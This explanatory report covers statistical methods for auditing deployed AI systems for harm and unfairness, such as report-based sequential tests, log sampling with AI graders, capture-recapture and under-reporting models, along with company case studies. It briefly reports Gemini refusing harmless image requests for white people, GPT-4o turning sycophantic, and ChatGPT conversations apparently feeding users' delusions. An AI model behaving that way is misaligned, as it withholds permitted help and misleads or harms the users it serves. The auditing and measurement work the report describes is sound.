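A company would want to know about a problem as early as possible, but if it reran an ordinary significance test after every report, it would eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks them. One of these works like a gambler's winnings. Each group starts with a score of 1, and each new report multiplies the score by

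1 + λ(x − βμ),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, which the algorithm adjusts as it goes. If μ is 10%, β is 1.5 and λ is 1, a report from the group multiplies the score by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. When the group sends exactly 15% of reports, the gains and losses balance on average. When it sends more, the score grows on average.

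The test flags a group when its score reaches the number of groups divided by α, the false-alarm rate the auditor has chosen. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the threshold is 290. The chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is then at most α. However, a flag counts as correct whenever the group is over-represented among reports, even if the only reason is that its members report more readily.

### Vaccines and mortgages

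Dai and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. They selected reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

The gambling test, run on the reports in the order they arrived, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Someone monitoring the database at the time would have needed a reason to single it out, which the researchers suggest doctors' early case studies could have provided.

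The second trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders. The researchers defined harm as the refusal of an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They had no complaints to analyse, so they simulated them under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would report. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows averages over 100 simulations with the gambling test.

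| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did have more unjustified refusals, even when most reports came from people whose refusal did not count as harm. But a higher β made the test stricter and far slower, and in one simulation the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without invalidating the result. A quicker but less rigorous test sometimes did badly. In one setting it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups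 it flagged first had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

None of these tests would help group A in the opening example. Its over-representation is exactly 1, so any flag would be a false alarm, and collecting more reports would only confirm that its share is 10%. Because group A's report-to-incidence ratio is 55% of the average, its relative risk would have to be about 2.2 before its over-representation reached even 1.2. An auditor can therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't be reassured by the absence of one.

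### Collecting reports in order to find patterns

A test like this needs a system that collects reports about one product and looks for patterns in them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which people affected by the product report specific experiences, the organisation running the system combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

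The second and third parts distinguish the proposal from an ordinary complaints desk. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but according to the paper, no enforcement action or legislation is known to have resulted from them. VAERS, by contrast, exists to detect side effects that people report unusually often.

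Twitter served as an improvised version of such a system when GPT-4o became sycophantic. So many users shared examples that the pattern was obvious, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions seemed to have grown over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those posts led to no comparable response. The paper suggests this was partly because the problem was harder to fix, and partly because Reddit encourages individual stories. Reports of a flaw are even less likely to spread if it affects few people or doesn't make an entertaining post.

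Who runs the reporting system also matters. A provider knows when it changed the product and can fix problems, but it can also ignore or conceal what it learns. A deployer has some influence over its own staff and the provider. For example, a hospital might learn from clinicians' reports that an AI note-taker makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, then warn its staff and tell the vendor. An outside organisation can apply public pressure but may run out of money. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gathered reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that non-English speakers were worst affected by recommendations they regretted. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

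More reports would still not show how much harm goes unreported, and people may send some false ones to damage a product. To estimate total harm, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on someone deciding to complain.

### Sampling the logs

The most direct way to estimate how often a system gives harmful answers is to grade a random sample of its outputs, which counts harmful answers whether or not users noticed anything wrong. If reviewers grade 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find 100 harmful ones, the prevalence is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

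Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses this approach every day to estimate the share of all views that go to content breaking a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company samples what users saw that day, and an AI model grades each item. Pinterest can then break down the results by country or by part of the site without taking another sample.

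Because violations are rare, most of the grading in a simple random sample would go to harmless content. Pinterest is therefore more likely to sample an item if many people saw it or if the company's safety software gave it a high risk score. It corrects for this by weighting, so an item that was ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts for a tenth as much. The risk score affects only the chance of selection, so content with a low score can still enter the sample and count as a violation.

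In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Relying on the scores too heavily can make the estimate less precise, because a few low-risk items then carry very large weights. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores made the interval around the estimate about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, but extreme use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did.

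Pinterest also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The company keeps the levels confidential, so outsiders can't check how large the difference is. Still, the comparison supports the main reason for sampling, because a company that tracked only reports would have missed much of what the sample showed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures count users who seemed to be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT responded well. OpenAI warns that because such events are rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers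 significantly.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true prevalence, the share of outputs flagged is

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

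π = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.8% of outputs. The corrected prevalence is 0.008/0.79, or about 1.0%. In a sample of 100,000 outputs, about 1,013 are harmful. The grader catches 810 of them and misses 203. It also flags 990 harmless outputs, so more than half of its 1,800 flags are wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity, as the table shows for the same 1.8% flagged and 80% sensitivity.

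| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25% |
| 99.5% | 1.64% |
| 99% | 1.01% |
| 98.5% | 0.38% |
| 98.2% or lower | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity fixed at 99%, the estimate is 1.16% at 70% sensitivity and 0.90% at 90%. When almost every output is harmless, even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

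An auditor measures the AI grader's accuracy by having people grade some of the same outputs. If they check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader flagged 10, the estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. In the example, the true prevalence could then be between zero and about 1.6%. Checking 10,000 harmless outputs and finding 100 false flags would narrow the prevalence range to about 0.7–1.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the main sample and the human check. It also suggests a small pilot to decide how to divide the human grading. For rare harms, most of the human grading should go to harmless outputs.

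Small checks are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to count how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. It estimated the grader's specificity at 96.8% from 94 cases, three of which the grader got wrong. Whenever the grader marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected estimate fell below zero and the researchers set it to zero. An auditor who gets a zero in this way has shown only that false flags could account for everything the grader found, so there may still be harm.

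The correction also doesn't work when a grader misses nearly all failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI grader that caught only about 20% of known failure patterns in customer transactions. In one case it flagged nothing, and correcting a flag rate of zero still gives zero. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a grader provides almost no information about the true prevalence.

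Estimates can also be wrong if they assume that a grader is equally accurate everywhere. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark two models' answers to exam questions. He measured their accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. When he used one model's human-checked answers to correct the results for both, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

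The same mistake could create a false gap between groups of users. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful in each of two groups, but the grader's specificity is 99% for one group and 98% for the other, perhaps because it misreads a dialect. It will flag 1.79% and 2.78% of answers, respectively. If the auditor corrects both figures using a specificity of 99%, the estimates will be 1.0% and 2.25%. Auditors therefore need to check the grader separately for each group.

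Fiedler found that a poor AI grader distorted the estimate less under a different method, PPI++. This method starts with the share of harmful outputs in the human-graded sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the AI's flag rates in the full sample and the human-graded one. A poor grader still makes the estimate less precise. Humans also have to grade outputs from the model under audit, so the auditor can't save money by reusing old grades.

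People also disagree about harm. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The auditor should have several people grade each output in the calibration sample, and report how much the estimate changes under a stricter or looser reading of the criteria.

### What the logs leave out

Privacy limits how closely anyone can examine logs. Users may have told a chatbot about an illness or a crime, and business customers may forbid the provider from reading their data. Pinterest reduces the risk to privacy by grading content without the identities of the users who saw it, restricting who can open the samples and limiting how long it keeps them. It uses the grades only for measurement, never to take action against a user.

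Anthropic's researchers used a tool called Clio, which has an AI model read conversations and describe clusters of similar ones, so staff see only the summaries. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they could not follow one person over the several weeks that some delusions and dependent relationships take to develop.

These protections make it harder to check the grader. If staff may read only conversations users have agreed to share, the human-graded sample comes from volunteers, who may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with conversations users had rated. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the conversations had changed or different people had started rating them.

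Even with full access, a reviewer sees only what happened in the system. The log of Rentwise's answer to the housing adviser would not show that a tenant relied on it and lost her home. A wrong answer can also look correct to a reviewer who doesn't know the local law, or whose copy of the log leaves out the user's documents. Logs are therefore most useful for finding harms that a competent reader can recognise in the output.

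### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, then catching a second batch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that fewer tagged animals in the second batch suggest a larger population. An auditor can treat user reports and log review as the two catches.

Suppose reports reveal 200 harmful outputs and log review reveals 150, with 10 in both. The log review found 10 of the 200 reported cases, or 5%. If it found 5% of all cases, there must be 150/0.05 = 3,000 of them. In general,

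N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each source and m is the number found by both. The two sources together identified 340 different cases, so about 2,660 remain unseen.

This estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. One more match would have lowered it from 3,000 to about 2,730. A version by the statistician Chapman corrects for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

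Here the method gives an estimate of about 2,760, with an approximate 95% interval of 1,300 to 4,200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as a sample.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, so that a reported case is no more likely than any other to turn up in the log review. This is often false, because obvious harms are easier for both users and reviewers to notice, and the method then underestimates the total. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful outputs, of which 1,000 are obvious and 9,000 are subtle. Users and reviewers each find 10% of the obvious ones and 1% of the subtle ones. Each source then has 190 cases, with about 11 in common, and the estimate is about 3,300, or a third of the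 true number.

The estimate will instead be too high if each source tends to find what the other misses, because the overlap will be too small. Users might report wrong facts about their own lives, which no reviewer could spot, while reviewers find stereotypes that users overlook. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If 20 cases were in both sources but half of their reports lacked a conversation number, the auditor would count 10 matches and get an estimate of 3,000 instead of 1,500.

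An auditor usually can't detect these problems from the estimate itself. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from logs. On a live system, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in a simulation where logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that one of the sources could not detect, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the error did not show in the output.

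If log review uses a random sample and an accurate grader, the auditor doesn't need capture-recapture. Finding 150 harmful outputs in a 5% sample implies about 3,000 overall. The overlap between user reports and the sample is then more useful as a check on the grader, because the auditor can see how many of the confirmed reports in the sample the grader flagged. The grader will probably do worse on cases that no user noticed.

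### Surveys and planted errors

A survey can reach people who were harmed but did not complain, as Instagram's BEEF survey did. In the opening example, a survey of 2,000 people from group A and 2,000 other users would find about 80 harmed people in group A and 40 among the others, assuming that everyone answered and that those harmed had recognised it. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could then estimate that 4,000 members of group A had been harmed and, since the group made 40 reports, that only 1% of those harmed had reported it.

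Surveys miss harm that people don't know they suffered. If members of group A report fewer errors because they notice fewer, they will also mention fewer in a survey. People who had a bad experience may also be more willing to respond, or may already have stopped using the product.

Auditors can estimate how many errors a review misses by adding outputs with known errors to the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors and also find 140 real ones, there are probably about 200 real errors in the material they reviewed. Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true number is higher. Auditors can make planted errors more realistic by copying errors from past incidents.

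A company can learn how often users notice and report mistakes by giving a paid panel a version of the product with known errors, then explaining the errors afterwards. It shouldn't plant harmful errors in the answers it gives to the public. Panel members expect to be tested, so they will probably report a larger share of the errors than ordinary users would.

Accidental bugs provide more natural evidence of how often users report errors. When a company discovers a bug, it can often identify everyone who received a faulty answer and count how many of them complained before it announced the problem. If two groups of 5,000 people received the faulty answer, and 50 people complained in one group and 100 in the other, the reporting rates are 1% and 2%. These rates apply to that type of error and may not hold for subtler ones.

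### Estimating which groups report less

City governments have a similar problem, because they rely on residents to report fallen trees and flooded streets. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems or may simply not report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people report it. The estimated reporting rate is

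λ = number of further reports ÷ total time between first reports and inspections.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 fallen trees, and inspectors reach each tree 10 days after its first report. Over those 1,000 tree-days in each neighbourhood, residents of the first send 150 further reports and residents of the second send 50. The rates are therefore 0.15 and 0.05 reports per tree per day, which means the first report of a fallen tree takes an average of about 7 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 days in the second. If a passer-by or a private group clears each tree after 30 days, about 1% of trees would go unreported in the first neighbourhood, compared with 22% in the second. These figures assume that reports arrive independently and at a steady rate.

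The researchers applied a more detailed version to over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after the researchers allowed for the type of incident. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of White residents. An AI company could use the same method for a flaw that many people encounter, such as a wrong answer to a common question. The method doesn't work for a mistake in one person's private conversation, because nobody else can send a duplicate report.

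Another method uses reports of similar cases to infer harm that nobody reported. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, reason that if every area around a neighbourhood reports flooding, the neighbourhood probably flooded too, even if nobody there reported it. They tested this on flood reports from New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Using reports from about the first four hours, when 177 of 2,221 areas had reported a flood, their model predicted later reports better than models that ignored under-reporting. It also estimated lower reporting rates in areas with fewer White residents and fewer homeowners. Inspectors assigned using its predictions would have gone to those areas more often than inspectors assigned using the other models.

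For a chatbot, the "neighbours" could be similar questions. If most people who ask about eviction report that the answer left out a deadline, but people who ask in Spanish do not, the answers to the Spanish questions may well have the same fault. The inference fails when a fault affects only one group, which is the pattern an auditor of unfair outcomes looks for. The model also assumes that no reports are false.

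Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show that it can be possible to compare two groups without knowing how much either under-reports. Their method, PURPLE, looks at which kinds of cases people report within each group. Suppose that in both groups, conversations about eviction lead to reports four times as often as conversations about repairs. If the reporting rate is constant within each group, eviction conversations must be four times as likely to cause harm. Half of group A's conversations are about eviction, compared with a fifth of group B's. The ratio of harm is then

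(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.6.

Group A experiences about 1.6 times as much harm per conversation, whatever the two reporting rates are. The method works only if there are no false reports, every harmed person in a group is equally likely to report, and the same kind of conversation carries the same risk in both groups.

The last assumption is a serious limitation for a fairness audit. PURPLE can show that a group suffers more harm because it uses the product for riskier things, but it assumes that the product is equally likely to harm both groups when they do the same thing. If the chatbot were twice as likely to harm group A in every kind of conversation, the reports would look the same as if group A were twice as likely to report harm. The checks the paper proposes for its assumptions can't detect this kind of difference. If the group with more harm overall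 also faces a higher risk in the same kinds of conversation, the estimate is too low, but the auditor can still use it as a minimum.

### Choosing a method

For most AI companies, a random sample of logs is the best starting point, because it covers every user and doesn't depend on assumptions about who complains. A survey can then cover consequences that don't appear in the logs, and the auditor can use reports to decide which kinds of harm to look for. The other methods are useful mainly when the company lacks full access to its logs or needs to check an estimate.

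| Method | What it needs | What it finds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing shares of reports and users | Each group's share of users, and a limit on how much more one group reports | Groups that send too many reports | Misses harmed groups that report less than average |
| Random log sample with graders | Access to logs, and human grades for each group | Prevalence of harm visible in the output | Small errors in specificity distort estimates of rare harm |
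| Capture-recapture | Two independent sources with exact matching of cases | Approximate number of cases that both sources missed | Too low if both find the same easy cases; too high if matches are missed |
| User survey | A random sample of users or affected people | Harm that people recognised but did not report | Misses unnoticed harm; people who answer may be unusual |
| Planted errors | Realistic errors with known answers | Share of errors that reviewers miss | Too optimistic if planted errors are easier to spot |
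| Duplicate reports | Problems that several people can see, with report times | How quickly different groups report | Doesn't work for errors in private conversations |
| Reports from similar cases | Harm that tends to affect similar cases together | Places or topics where silence probably hides harm | Misjudges faults that affect only one group |
| PURPLE | Details of each case, and equal risk for similar cases in both groups | Ratio of harm between groups | Can't distinguish worse treatment from readier reporting |

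## Whether internal audits catch unfair outcomes

Companies can also use a log sample to test earlier audits. If the sample shows that a chatbot gives one group worse answers, and last year's auditors passed that chatbot, either they missed the problem or the chatbot has changed since. A company that checked enough products this way could estimate what share of unfair outcomes its audits catch. No AI company appears to have published such an estimate, so the evidence is mostly individual cases.

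### What would count as proof

The most direct study would give auditors a set of systems with known faults. Suppose engineers build 50 systems that each treat one group worse, and auditors who haven't been told the faults find them in 30 of the systems. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The set should also include fair systems, because auditors who objected to everything would find every fault.

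A company could also choose at random which products to audit. It might audit 20 of 40 similar products, then have other staff measure the gaps in outcomes between groups in all 40 a year later. Without random selection, the company would probably audit its riskiest products, and these could still have larger gaps than the rest even if the audits had narrowed them.

Research on companies rarely uses anything close to either design. Only two of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, and studies of practitioners don't show whether users get fairer results. Most of the evidence comes from a few countries. Of the 161 papers, 130 include participants from the United States and nine include participants from Asia.

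The published cases are a biased selection. Companies decide which of their own studies to release, and have reason to prefer those that found small gaps or problems they have already solved. Leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal problems that someone thinks the company ignored. Hardly anyone hears about a routine audit that got a gap fixed before launch, or about a weak test that passed an unfair product whose users never noticed the problem. Counting the known successes and failures therefore can't establish how often audits catch unfair outcomes, though the cases do show how audits succeed and fail.

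### Twitter tested its photo cropping twice

Twitter's cropping algorithm, which users suspected of favouring white faces, had passed a bias test before it launched. The algorithm predicted where people would look first in a photo and centred the crop there. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff combined two faces from different groups into one image and recorded which face the algorithm chose. They repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias.

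After the complaints, three Twitter employees ran a much larger version of the test. They drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). An algorithm with no preference would choose each group half the time. The table shows the results, which Twitter also summarised in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

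| Comparison | Group the algorithm favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The first test was probably too small. With 200 trials, a result has to differ from 50% by about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the algorithm really chose white faces 54% of the time, the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. About 1,200 trials would have raised the chance to 80%. The two tests also used different photographs, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

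The second test had weaknesses too. One of the groups had only 213 photographs, which the random draws reused many times. The reported one-point margin of error therefore applies to this collection of pictures and less to photos on Twitter in general. The results also depended on the set-up. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. They suspected that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds in most of the pictures. A Twitter user who had run 92 trials on a plain white background found that the algorithm favoured Black faces.

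Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped photos to women's bodies. The researchers checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. About three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. This suggests the complaint described rare cases, though samples this small can't rule out a small difference between men and women.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using the algorithm to crop photos, because even equal selection rates would leave users with no say in how a picture represented them. By May 2021, the company was showing standard-sized photos in full on its iPhone and Android apps. But it had already said in October 2020, before the second analysis was complete, that it wanted to rely less on automatic cropping, so the complaints may have contributed as much to the change as the audit did. The audit added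 a measurement of the bias, along with published code that let outsiders check it.

### Amazon and Amsterdam abandoned their tools

Amazon's staff caught a bias in its recruiting software that the public knew nothing about. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began in 2014 to build software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team trained 500 models on résumés from the previous ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software favoured men for technical jobs. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

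Engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. One source said the software favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The story is weaker evidence for internal checking than it first appears. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, who gave no error rates and did not describe how the staff tested for bias. They also said the software recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results, so Amazon might have abandoned it even without the bias. An accurate but biased tool would have been a harder test of the company's principles. The software may also have affected some applicants before Amazon abandoned it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they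 had looked at its recommendations.

Amsterdam offers a better-documented case, although the city was checking a system for its own use. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* describes Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications officials should investigate for possible fraud or error. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The city's data scientists reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap, and then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023.

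In the live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, so the city ended the project. The corrected model would have passed a test on past data alone. The pilot exposed the new bias because it used current applicants and compared the model with the process it was meant to replace.

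In both cases the tool was ineffective as well as unfair. By dropping it, the organisation wrote off the money it had already spent but gave up little future benefit. Neither case shows what managers would do with an unfair system that was profitable.

### Political amplification without a known cause

Twitter's next study had a better design than most auditors can use. When the company introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old one, which showed the newest posts first. This group had nearly two million daily users by the time of the study. Researchers could use it to compare how far the same politicians' posts spread with and without the algorithm.

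"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined posts by elected officials in seven countries from April to August 2020. In every country except Germany, Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources in the US. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

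Twitter published the results in October 2021 and said that it knew what was happening but not why. The cause mattered because, under the company's standard, unequal amplification was a problem only if it came from how the algorithm was built, not from how people used the service. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from New York University's CSMaP, proposed an explanation based on users' behaviour. It found that conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning that their posts attracted far more replies, many of them hostile, than likes. An algorithm that counts replies as a sign of interest would show those posts to more people.

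That explanation doesn't clearly excuse the algorithm, since counting mockery as interest is a design choice. A standard that separates how the algorithm was built from how users behave is hard to apply when the algorithm learns from that behaviour. Twitter called for "root cause analysis" before deciding on any changes, and a year later it dissolved the team responsible for this work.

Outside researchers later found a similar pattern. In a 2026 experiment published in *Nature* and summarised by Nature Asia, the algorithmic feed of X, formerly Twitter, showed users more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. The company had changed both its owner and its algorithm by then, so the two patterns may be separate effects with different causes. Even so, measuring the tilt in 2021 did not lead to a lasting correction.

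### Small gaps in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a counterfactual test of whether ChatGPT treats people differently according to their names, which it may remember from earlier conversations. The researchers varied only the user's name, and an AI grader judged whether the differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers used the grader to look for patterns across millions of real requests without reading the conversations.

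Overall quality, including accuracy, did not differ between groups. The grader found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases, but the figure depended on how finely OpenAI divided the data. In some subject areas it reached about 1% for older models, and the full paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), reports a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one task. Of the requests tested, "Write a story" produced stereotypes most often.

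These rates are low but uncertain. The grader agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender and less often on race. It also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, perhaps partly because it missed more of them. The named tasks covered only about a third of requests, and the study dealt mainly with English and common US names. Someone whose dialect or life story reveals their background could get worse answers without giving a name. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the private conversations, but OpenAI published the instructions it used so that they could run similar tests.

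OpenAI did not announce a specific fix, but it added the method to its standard evaluations, which should help it notice if a new model is worse than the last one. The grader's errors matter less for that comparison, provided they affect both models equally.

AI laboratories have since published similar studies of political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and compared the answers. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Each company chose its own definition of bias and used AI models to grade the answers. Anthropic's result is somewhat easier to trust because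 the company released the test for others to run and reported that a competitor scored higher.

### What Google missed in Gemini's pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew historical figures inaccurately. When asked for German soldiers from 1943, for example, it produced people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Users also reported that it refused some requests for pictures of white people while fulfilling the same requests for other groups. Within about three weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

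Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the model to show a range of people because earlier image generators had produced stereotypes, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people that August with a newer model, at first only for paying users.

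Google had therefore created one kind of unfairness while correcting another. A test that measured only the diversity of the pictures would have given the model a good score. A simple counterfactual test could have caught the refusals by changing "Black" to "white" in a few hundred harmless requests and comparing how often the model declined. Raghavan's account doesn't describe what Google tested before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the company lacked such a test or overlooked a bad result.

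### Meta's disputed research

NBC News reported in July 2020 that researchers at Facebook, now Meta, had found a large racial gap in 2019 when they studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. US users whose activity suggested that they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts under these rules than users whose activity suggested that they were white. The researchers said managers told them to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share their findings with colleagues. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules without letting the researchers test it.

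Facebook did not deny telling some researchers to stop, but said their method was flawed. Inferring people's race can distort a measured gap, but that would be a reason to repeat the study with better data. The employees said the company did not allow even the same test on the revised rules. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that internal auditors face a conflict of interest, and cites as evidence reports that Facebook suppressed researchers' warnings.

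Meta has given a similar answer about research on wellbeing. In a court filing made public in November 2025, lawyers for US school districts said the company had ended a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had spent years making its products safer for teenagers. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

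The lawsuits concern harm to young people, not unequal treatment of groups, and a verdict about misleading the public doesn't establish whether any particular study was sound. But the disputes suggest it would be useful for auditors to ask whether managers who reject an unwelcome study because of its method then fund a better one.

### Do companies test for the wrong harms?

Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, argue that companies miss many unfair outcomes because they test for misuse and provocation instead of ordinary use. The paper reviews ten public reports on language models: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. The reports contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination, and 14 of these used public benchmarks.

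They classified 17 of the 23 as "seeing red" to some extent. These evaluations assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly hateful material. In one, testers were told to make the AI "behave badly". Other evaluations used artificial questions. In one benchmark item, Nancy and Donald stayed after class to talk to their maths teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

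Most people don't use a chatbot like this. They might ask for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In an example from the researchers' earlier work, the model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student. That story contains no slur, so a grader that scores one answer at a time for toxicity will pass it, even if students with Latino names nearly always struggle in the model's stories.

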